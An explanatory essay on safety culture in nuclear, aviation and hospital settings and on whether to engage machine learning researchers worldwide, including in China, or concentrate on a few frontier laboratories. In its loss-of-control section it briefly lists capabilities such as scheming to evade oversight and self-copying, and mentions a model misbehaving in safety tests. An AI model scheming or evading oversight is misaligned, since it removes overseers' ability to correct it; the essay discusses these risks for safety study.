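# Safety culture among machine learning researchers, and the case for engaging them across countries

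## What safety culture is and how machine learning research is organised

Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organisation or profession gives safety when it conflicts with other aims, such as speed, cost or prestige. Nuclear engineers coined the term in the 1980s, and airlines, railways and hospitals later adopted it. More recently, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have begun to apply it to machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of them want to reach university and company researchers who do not specialise in AI safety, in every country with a serious research base, including China. Others think the effort would be wasted or harmful. Both views rely on assumptions about what a safety culture is and how much protection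 it gives, and older industries have decades of evidence on these questions.

### From Chernobyl to a definition

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The design had serious flaws, and the operators had switched off protective systems. Later that year the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident. The phrase became widely used before people agreed on its meaning, so the panel defined it in a separate document, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The document defines safety culture as the set of traits and attitudes, in an organisation and its staff, that ensures nuclear plant safety issues come before everything else and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

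The panel chose those words to cover structure as well as attitude. Managers supply a framework (clear responsibilities, enough staff, independent checks) and staff respond to it. The last phrase requires attention in proportion to the hazard, so somebody has to judge how big the hazard is. That is harder in a young field like machine learning than in reactor engineering.

The IAEA has since widened the definition to cover protection and safety in general. Its 2016 wording appears in *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. Other industries have their own definitions. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists four in *What is safety culture?*, including "the way we do things around here", and accepts that no universal definition exists.

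The advisory panel expected every organisation to read its description and answer, "But this is what we do already". So it added pages of questions that an outsider could put to managers and staff. Much of what it wanted to know comes under five heads:

- What leaders do when safety costs them something. Do managers use a delayed start-up to show staff that safety comes first? Do rewards depend on output alone? Can anyone name a promotion that turned on the candidate's attitude to safety?
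- Whether people report near misses, the errors that could have caused harm and happened not to. An encouraging sign is a report of a mistake that somebody corrected at once, with no detectable effect. The panel kept discipline for gross negligence and repeated failings, but warned against punishing people in ways that teach them to hide errors.
- Whether people can raise concerns. Junior staff need a route to the top of the organisation, and they need to know that it exists. The IAEA's later list of ten traits, which the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reproduces, adds freedom from retaliation, intimidation and harassment.
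- Who can stop the work. The 1991 document asks staff to stop and think when a problem arises, and to forgo shortcuts. Many hazardous industries now go further and let any worker halt a job without permission.
- What happens after a failure. Investigators should go through each significant event with the staff who were involved, and somebody should check later that the promised fixes were real.

The same document has a short list of questions for research organisations that apply surprisingly well to machine learning. Do researchers know how others will use their results? Do they state the limits of those results, and report misuse when they see it? If new findings undermine an earlier safety analysis, whom do they tell, and where can they appeal if that person ignores them? The panel was thinking of people who supply data to reactor engineers, but it counted the "background community of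 science and engineering" among the contributors to a plant's safety. The idea that a safety culture should include researchers who never work directly with the dangerous machine is therefore about as old as the term.

### Can organisations run dangerous technology safely?

Two schools of thought give different answers, and much of what one expects from safety culture depends on which is nearer the truth.

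In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technologies for long periods with very few serious accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and with a utility that ran a nuclear plant. On a carrier's flight deck, a low-ranking sailor who sees a hazard can suspend landings. When a problem arises, decisions move to whoever understands it best, then move back up the hierarchy once it has passed.

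Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five principles, which the Evidence Synthesis Program of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) summarised in 2019. Preoccupation with failure means treating a near miss as a sign of weakness rather than as evidence that the system coped. Reluctance to simplify means accepting that complex work can fail in new ways. Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what the system is doing now. Resilience comes from training for many unlikely emergencies. Deference to expertise means listening to the person with the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank.

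The researchers picked organisations with good safety records and then looked for habits that might explain them. They had no matching set of organisations that had accidents, so it is unclear whether those organisations lacked the same habits.

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposite view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He asked two things about a technology. How complex are its interactions, that is, can small faults in separate parts combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can follow? And how tightly coupled is it, that is, how quickly does trouble in one part spread to the next, with no slack in which to intervene? Where a system is both complex and tightly coupled, Perrow argued, serious accidents are "normal": rare, perhaps, but a consequence of how the system works. Extra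 safety devices may not help, because each one is a further part that can interact with the rest. Nor can management easily escape the bind. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled obedience, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both. (The Berkeley group's reply was that carriers do exactly this, by switching between the two.)

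Nancy Leveson, an engineer who founded much of the field of system safety, objects to both, and her objection matters for software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out her argument that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component can meet its specification every time and still contribute to a disaster because the specification did not fit the situation. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions.

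Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, think Perrow's analysis is especially worrying for AI because the models are so complex. How tightly coupled the systems are varies. Training seems to have some slack, since a company can halt a run for a week and lose only time and money. There is much less slack when a model is acting on its own across many computer systems. Spreading good habits among the people who build such systems would make them meaningfully safer if the Berkeley researchers are right, but only slightly safer if Perrow is. In that case, it would be better to redesign the technology or leave some of it unbuilt.

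### How Challenger's engineers got used to a warning

The best-known study of a safety culture going wrong is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. The design allowed no damage to the rings.

After the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The rings were not designed to erode, so the engineers took the damage seriously. They measured it, ran tests which suggested that a ring would still seal with much more erosion, noted that there was a second ring behind the first, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When later flights produced erosion within the range they had already analysed, they no longer treated it as a surprise. By 1985 they were finding damage after most flights. In January of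 that year, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past a primary ring. The engineers reviewed that too, and the flights continued.

Vaughan saw the same cycle each time: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review of the evidence, a formal decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Each safe return then counted as evidence in the next review. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freeze forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of that earlier cold flight. NASA managers challenged their data, which were patchy, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger lifted off the next morning. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

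Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a known departure from its safety rules as acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. She found that people had mostly followed procedure, through review after review, while what they considered acceptable shifted. Earlier accounts had blamed managers who broke the rules under schedule pressure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stresses the political, economic and cultural conditions that made this possible, and how knowledge about the rings was scattered across many NASA teams and contractors.

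The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, explained the logical error in a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote. Erosion was a warning that the equipment was not behaving as its designers expected. The fact that it had not yet led to a catastrophe did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe, unless somebody fully understood why it occurred. A company that develops AI could make the same error. A model might misbehave in a safety test, the team might find a plausible explanation and release it without trouble, and the next team might then cite that release as evidence of safety.

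### Measuring safety climate

Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, so they usually measure safety culture by surveying staff about how their workplace treats safety. The staff's answers are called safety climate. Workers typically rate how far they agree that management acts quickly on hazards, or that a supervisor would back someone who slowed down to be careful.

Safety climate predicts accidents up to a point. *How is safety climate formed?* (He and colleagues, 2019) calls it a robust predictor of safety outcomes, citing several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. One of these, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), compared traits of individual workers with features of their situation. Knowledge and motivation were most closely associated with how safely people behaved, but the climate of the work group had the strongest association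 with accidents and injuries. Across this literature, the correlations between climate and injuries are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, after correction for measurement error. Squaring them shows that climate accounts for between 4 and 16 per cent of the variation in injuries. This is respectable for a questionnaire, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Even that correlation may overstate how well the surveys predict accidents. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) point out in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that many studies compared a survey with injuries that came before it. Workers who have just watched a colleague get hurt will probably think less of their managers, so part of the correlation may come from accidents affecting climate. Nearly all the accidents in these studies are also common ones, such as falls, cuts and strained backs. Reactor explosions are too rare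 to correlate with survey results, and a good record on small injuries can mislead. On the day in April 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew up, visiting executives were aboard, in part to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work.

The National Academies committee that reviewed safety culture at the US Federal Aviation Administration had a different reservation about surveys: they capture only the surface of a culture at one moment. In 2022 the agency's aviation safety office used a general questionnaire about organisational culture. Only 30 per cent of staff replied, and some of them could not see how the questions related to their jobs. A shorter survey in 2023, based on the IAEA's ten traits, had a response rate of 37 per cent, compared with 70 per cent or more at the US nuclear regulator. The committee thought the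 scores mattered less than the conversations between managers and staff that a survey can start.

### The hospital experiment

Correlations cannot show whether deliberate efforts to improve a culture prevent accidents. Hospitals provide the closest thing to a test, because many have adopted the five principles of high-reliability organisations and then measured the results.

In the four most comprehensive programmes that the VA Evidence Synthesis Program reviewed, serious safety events fell by 55 to 100 per cent, and the reductions grew over time. The programmes trained staff to prevent errors, coached leaders, investigated mistakes more thoroughly and shared the lessons. They were expensive. One children's hospital raised its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 in five years, and the budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million.

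But none of the studies had a control group over the same period, and a hospital that starts such a programme may be improving because of other changes it is making or a trend across all hospitals. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies. In one, which covered 32 children's hospitals and also had no control group, serious events fell by 32 per cent in three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. A better-designed study from 2025 compared 18 VA facilities that had adopted the programme early with 121 others. Staff at the early adopters gave higher ratings for openness about errors and fair treatment of people who made them, and filed more safety reports, but the two groups did not differ significantly in serious safety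 events.

I would not call that last comparison the most informative. It comes from a single study, serious events are rare enough that random variation could hide a real effect, and a hospital may look worse on paper as it improves because its staff report more. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) provides some contrary evidence. In 25 children's hospitals, it found no association between the overall high-reliability score and serious harm, but hospitals with better scores on the culture component had less serious harm (odds ratio 0.63, confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95). However, these 25 hospitals volunteered from 95 that were invited, so they may not be representative. Programmes of this kind seem to change what staff say and report, but their effect on disasters remains unproven.

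### Why nobody can install a culture

The record may be mixed partly because organisations copy only the visible parts of a safety culture. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein distinguished a culture's artefacts (posters, procedures, reporting forms) from its professed values and from the assumptions its members share so deeply that they seldom state them. Artefacts are the easiest to change and assumptions the hardest. The 1991 nuclear report warned that carrying out good practices mechanically is not enough. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where companies may adopt audits and documentation as rituals without asking how they make outcomes safer.

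Schein (2014) illustrates the difference with a hospital that could not get its doctors to wash their hands often enough, despite rules and campaigns. Eventually someone brought groups of doctors together and sincerely asked them why. The doctors said that washing was inconvenient and took too much time, and one result was the easy-to-reach washing points now found throughout hospitals. The earlier efforts had tried to persuade the doctors without making washing easier.

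The National Academies committee notes that an organisation's safety culture can regress when leaders leave or complacency sets in, and that a large organisation contains several subcultures. It also notes that, for newcomers to aviation, the assumptions that make a start-up good at developing products may work against the discipline that safe operation requires. Whether the nuclear and aviation model fits AI companies is disputed, because they compete on speed and change their products every few months.

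### Who does machine learning research

Machine learning researchers don't need a licence, as nuclear reactor operators do. Anyone with the skills and a computer can do research, and no professional body can bar them from it. Most researchers work in universities or companies and publish at large annual conferences, the most prestigious of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Other researchers review the submissions as volunteers, within weeks. Many authors post a preprint, a paper that has not yet gone through review, on a public server, and people across the world may be building on it within days. Research can therefore spread without approval from an editor or regulator.

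Frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, are a much smaller group. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, in China, DeepSeek. Training at that level takes far more computing power than a university can afford. These laboratories once published most of their findings, but several now keep their best methods to themselves.

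Knowledge still spreads beyond the organisations that develop it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These releases help outside researchers, including those who study safety, but the developer cannot recall the copies or stop someone from training the safeguards out of them. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, which they do often. In 2021, for example, a group of them left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Researchers who move may also bring good and bad habits with them.

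Researchers also move between countries. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2022. About 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. American institutions employed 42 per cent of them and Chinese institutions 28 per cent, compared with 59 and 11 per cent in 2019. One conference is an imperfect sample, and the count is several years old. Even so, a safety norm that reached only researchers trained in the West would miss roughly half of the field's leading authors, including many who work in American laboratories.

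### Capability, safety and loss of control

Researchers commonly divide their work into capability research, which enables AI systems to do more, and safety research, which tries to make sure that systems do what people intend and that people can correct them when they don't. Wasil and colleagues describe several branches of safety research. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find inputs that make it misbehave. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, so that researchers could distinguish an honest system from one that gives the same answers for bad reasons. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to say what the novice wants to hear. Researchers do this while experts can still check the answers, to prepare for a time when models know more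 than anyone supervising them.

The two are hard to separate. Safety researchers contributed much to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Kroll and colleagues complain that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functioning. They also reject framing AI as a disaster in itself, and would rather study how harm arises in systems that companies and governments already run.

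That framing nevertheless drives much of the case for reaching more researchers. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Wasil and colleagues include human extinction among the possible results and suggest, as an illustration, that a regulator might require developers to keep the risk below 1 in 100,000. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists capabilities that would make loss of control possible, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by experts from many countries. The list includes scheming (pursuing hidden aims while evading oversight), awareness of the system's own situation, persuasion, cyberattack, the ability to copy itself and keep running without help, and the ability to do AI research. Experts disagree about how likely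 or how near loss of control is. No industry has a record of such accidents from which to estimate the odds, so much of the evidence available beforehand would have to come from near misses that researchers were willing to report.

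## The case for engaging researchers widely and in every country

Broad engagement means any deliberate effort to inform, persuade or work with machine learning researchers, in any country, who do not specialise in AI safety. Its supporters include American computer scientists, Chinese policy scholars and Singaporean officials. Some worry about careless developers, some want more people working on safety, and some mainly hope to ease the rivalry between the United States and China. These reasons should be assessed separately, because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

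### One careless developer among ten

If an accident in one country can hurt people in all the others, everyone has an interest in the habits of the least careful developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from this premise. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio from Montreal, Stuart Russell from Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China. Russell made the same point at the India AI Impact Summit, where he said that a few countries develop advanced AI but its effects reach every country. Digital Watch covered the session in its *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

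Much can depend on one developer. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten developers could each cause a severe accident. Nine are careful, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year. The tenth is careless and has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that none of them causes an accident that year is 0.99⁹ × 0.90, or 0.822, which leaves a 17.8 per cent chance of at least one accident.

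| Change | Yearly chance of at least one severe accident |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| The nine careful developers go from 1% to 0.1% | 10.8% |
| The careless developer goes from 10% to 1% | 9.6% |
| Both | 1.9% |

Here, making the tenth developer ten times safer reduces the total risk more than making the other nine ten times safer, because the total cannot fall below 10 per cent while the tenth stays as it is.

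Economists study an extreme version of this, called a weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort anyone makes decides the outcome for everybody. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains that each player's best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others. In such a game, the nine developers would gain nothing by being more careful than the tenth. The ten-developer example is milder, since every developer's care lowers the total risk a little.

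The comparison also assumes that somebody can reach the careless developer, which may be careless precisely because its managers don't listen to outsiders. If a single campaign were certain to reform all nine careful developers, an attempt to reform the careless one would need about an 85 per cent chance of success to be worth as much. But if each developer has to be persuaded separately, the fair comparison is with reforming one careful developer, which lowers the total by only about 0.75 of a percentage point. A 9 per cent chance of reforming the careless one is then enough.

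The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent and equally harmful. But developers copy one another's techniques and may share the same flaw. Their accidents would then tend to happen in the same years, so the chance of at least one in a given year would be below 17.8 per cent, though a bad year could bring several. Accidents may also differ in the harm they do. If the nine careful developers had more capable models, so that an accident at any one of them did ten times the damage, they would account for about 90 per cent of the expected harm.

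The result changes most if only the leading developers can cause the harm. With three leaders at 1 per cent each, the yearly chance of an accident is 3.0 per cent. Reforming a careless developer outside that group does not change that, while cutting each leader's risk to 0.1 per cent lowers the total to 0.3 per cent. (With two leaders, the figures are 2.0 and 0.2 per cent.) People who would rather concentrate on a few laboratories tend to assume something like this. If the careless developer is one of the three leaders, the total is 11.8 per cent, and reforming it again reduces the risk most.

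However, other developers may soon match the leaders' current capabilities. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Unless someone builds defences in the meantime, a danger that only three developers can create this year may be within many others' reach next year.

The argument would also be weaker if most harm stayed where it started. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), argue that no country can contain AI risk alone. But their evidence includes a European count of 11,079 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 (about 3 per cent) affected more than one EU member state. The count covers cyber incidents in general and omits where the attackers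 were, so it is weak evidence of how often harm from AI crosses borders. Still, the claim that AI risk crosses borders is far more convincing for an engineered pathogen or a program that copies itself than for a faulty chatbot.

### Methods that ordinary engineers have to use

Safety methods only help if the people who build AI systems use them, and most of those people are not safety specialists. Russell has compared AI unfavourably with civil engineering, where making sure a bridge stays up is part of every bridge designer's job rather than a separate field.

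Casper and colleagues report that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Their clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery, where the science is comparatively mature but protection lags because common standards are lacking, adoption is slow, and users can strip safeguards out of a model. Getting developers everywhere to filter their training data would help more than further research.

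Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher, argued in a comment on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, that a larger community lowers the cost of safety methods and makes people readier to adopt them. He wanted machine learning researchers to treat AI at least as seriously as nuclear engineers treat the safety of power plants. He aimed to achieve this by offering them interesting problems and rewarding good work with prestige, because he expected philosophical arguments about superhuman machines to put them off. The paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and only hinted at human extinction. Hendrycks also thought that researchers who would not deal with familiar risks would be even harder to interest in unprecedented ones.

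Attracting researchers to safety work with interesting problems resembles how a hospital got its doctors to wash their hands by moving the basins closer. But these researchers may not share the concern behind a problem, and may drop it when a more interesting one appears.

Safety researchers have sometimes made their work hard for others to find. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they built their own channels for sharing knowledge, partly because those who expect human-level AI within a few years are reluctant to spend time on papers. An engineer in Shenzhen or São Paulo who follows the main conferences could easily miss their work.

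The adoption argument extends to countries with no frontier laboratory, since companies there deploy and modify models that others have trained. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank told the session in India that developing countries need help building safety into their systems before they deploy them widely. But according to Digital Watch, Gobind Singh Deo, a Malaysian minister, warned in the same session that rules will not be put into practice without an agency to enforce them. Casper and colleagues also call for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods. Reaching more engineers would be the wrong remedy if investigators found that the engineers behind most incidents already knew what to do but their managers had refused them the time to do it.

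### More people than a small field has

Hendrycks thought the open problems needed thousands of researchers, and proposed that over a third of the machine learning research community should work on safety. This was because he expected reliability and honesty to require the same rapid accumulation of small gains that improves a system's performance, and a few dozen committed people cannot produce those gains fast enough.

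80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, a guide from a British careers charity, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers in the world at a few hundred as of 2021. That number has grown since, but so has the number of people building more capable systems.

Many of the field's leading authors trained in China, so a recruitment drive should not stop at Western universities. Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, argued this in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*. They quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Beijing conference in 2023 that aligning advanced AI "requires the best minds from around the world". They also noted that 24 prominent academics, and participants in a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, supported spending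 at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and governance.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Safety Project", an international laboratory with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. The idea is that its standing would attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. The proposal treats safety research as a public good, meaning that everyone can use it once it exists and each country would prefer that another pay for it.

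Those facilities point to a weakness in the talent argument. Some researchers outside the large companies already feel that their work matters less because they can't study the best models. If the main shortage is access to those models, a thousand new recruits without it may add little. The argument would also be weaker if the newcomers mostly chose problems that make systems more useful rather than safer, or if AI systems soon did most of the routine research. It would be stronger if people who entered the field through ordinary university departments, including some outside the United States and Britain, produced important results.

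### Governments and their own scientists

Officials can easily suspect a foreigner who urges them to restrain their country's AI industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower AI development and said that slowing down globally would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* described his remarks as a Cold War playbook, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Officials would find it harder to dismiss the same warning from Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

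China offers some evidence that domestic scientists matter. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traced its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became interested in the subject in the late 2010s. The association has since given prominence to Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. 80,000 Hours adds that most Chinese think tanks have some tie to the government and therefore a more direct route to policymakers than many Western ones. On this view, anyone who wants the Chinese government to take loss of control seriously should engage Chinese researchers and let them make the case to officials.

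Scientists in China and the US can sometimes address politicians in the other country too. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill at which Xue and Zeng Yi appeared by video alongside two colleagues based in the West, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes the event in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). He suggests a joint committee of officials and scientists to work out shared warning signs for dangerous models, and he wants more open exchange between universities in the two countries.

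When a government appears to listen to scientists, they may have persuaded it, or it may be promoting those who already say what it wants to hear. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, stresses that the Communist Party wants AI as a source of national strength and that this severely constrains what individual scientists and companies can do. American leaders don't always defer to experts either. President Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 by saying that regulation would help China overtake the United States. The best test would be a case in which scientists asked their government for a real sacrifice, such as delaying an important model, and it agreed. If governments adopt only advice that requires no sacrifice, scientists' authority is a much weaker reason to engage them than it looks.

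### The belief that the other side will not slow down

In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson sets out a piece of reasoning that he often hears when he discusses AI safety:

1. America must slow down AI development before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
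4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises, and the first explains why it is bad news. Contact between researchers is meant to change the third premise. It might make the premise false, if Chinese researchers became worried enough to persuade their employers and officials, or it might show Americans that they are too confident in it. Contact could also influence Chinese readers of American news, who have plenty of reason to believe that America will not slow down.

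In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse attacks a cruder version of this argument, in which Americans ask why they should care about safety when China doesn't. He thinks this reasoning excuses a race to the bottom. Chinese officials have denied the premise. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and that China would not join in reckless competition (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*). In September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and added that no country or company could find solutions alone (Rediff, *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance*, 2026). But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the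 leading country to be careful.

The more serious objection is that the third premise may be true. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese companies and policymakers mostly believe that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. They worry more about political content, social stability and children's safety, and the companies are trying to catch up with American models. Chan asks why they would agree to slow down when they see no imminent crisis. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese laboratories take advanced AI more seriously than most people suppose, but expect to rely on the safety work of American laboratories. A frank conversation with researchers who held these views would leave an American more convinced of the third premise.

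The race argument for engagement also holds only if both governments fear a disaster more than they want a lead. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that this dynamic is real. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even a guarantee that China would slow down would give America no reason to do the same, and changing beliefs about the other side would be useless. Beliefs matter in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each side would rather both slowed down than race ahead alone, but will not risk being the only one to slow down.

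Contact between researchers could also help with the second premise, if it convinced both sides that the winner would be no safer than the loser. Sheehan doubts the popular idea that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the other, and says that nuclear security specialists find it hard to believe. His doubt is relevant because a less valuable lead is easier to give up. But whether the advantage would be decisive is a question about military power, on which machine learning researchers have no special authority.

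Some people who want a slowdown focus more on companies than on governments. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor in AI companies and a funder of safety research, told the session in India that the most pressing risk comes from laboratories racing one another towards superintelligence. Better relations with Chinese researchers will not stop that race if companies in the same city would keep racing each other even without China.

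In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that a government may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, especially in cyberspace, where the United States and China already distrust each other. Experts who have met and agreed on what their terms mean might help prevent that mistake, so contact would be useful even if neither country slowed its AI development. Xiao has watched such meetings and finds that many participants on both sides share the same concerns, though people who agree to attend are likely to be more concerned than their colleagues.

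In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, Zhang Yue similarly argues that the closer the two countries are in capability, the harder their companies will compete and the more their governments will need to talk. Zhang would exclude chip design and military AI from cooperation but include safety testing, incident reports and basic science. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about commercial rivals. Boeing and Airbus compete for every order but share safety information, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. If most safety work turned out to reveal how to build more capable systems, rivals could safely share little of what Zhang lists.

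### A career guide's case for working on China

80,000 Hours argues in its career advice that reducing catastrophic risk from AI is a global public good. Suppose a precaution costs one country $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the world's population. The precaution is worth taking for the world as a whole, but a country with a fifth of the population gains only $6 billion from it and so has a reason to leave it to others. Countries overcame this problem to protect the ozone layer. It is harder to overcome with AI, because a country that holds back may also give up a valuable lead.

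The guide then argues that people can make a difference here. China and the United States will probably not coordinate without deliberate effort, given their rivalry and their different political systems. Chinese researchers have shown some appetite for coordination. In a survey of 49 of them in early 2020, 96 per cent saw a need for international conventions and safeguards for the next generation of AI. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance in 2021. That figure was a rough guess, based partly on finding that 3 of the 60 people at two organisations worked on China. It is also out of date, and the field is presumably less neglected now that both governments are holding formal talks about AI.

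80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to achieve little, because the conditions for a large effect are unlikely to all hold at once. The person would have to be in the right place when somebody makes an important decision, and have the judgement to push it the right way. AI would have to be as consequential as 80,000 Hours supposes, and the coordination problem would have to be solvable but not about to be solved anyway. 80,000 Hours recommends the path because the rare successes could be very large. It also warns that time spent in China, or close ties there, can keep someone from holding a security clearance in the United States, and that cooperation may help people who want to use AI in harmful ways. Its firmest advice is to consult others before acting, because relations are so delicate that one person's mistake could set back everybody else's work.

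## The case for concentrating on a few laboratories

The opposing view is that people worried about AI should focus on the few companies that train the most capable models and largely ignore the rest of the profession. Those who hold this view may fear AI as much as anyone, but they doubt that a lecturer in Lyon or an engineer at a start-up in Jakarta could cause or prevent a catastrophe. Some also think that broad engagement does harm by drawing ambitious people into building powerful AI, letting ordinary work pass as safety research, provoking a backlash, and spreading ideas that would be safer if fewer people knew them.

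### Who has the computing power

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI work, at the end of 2025. The figures for the others were 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. These are middle estimates with wide ranges (Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but one million H100s are enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. If a catastrophe requires that much computing power, the people who could cause one work for a few employers. In that case, one manager who delays a training run might do more good than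 a thousand academics who attend a safety lecture.

Yet these developers probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power. The middle estimates for their computing power add up to 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, which would make their share 38 per cent. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, image generators and research in fields such as biology. Concentration could soon increase, though. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five.

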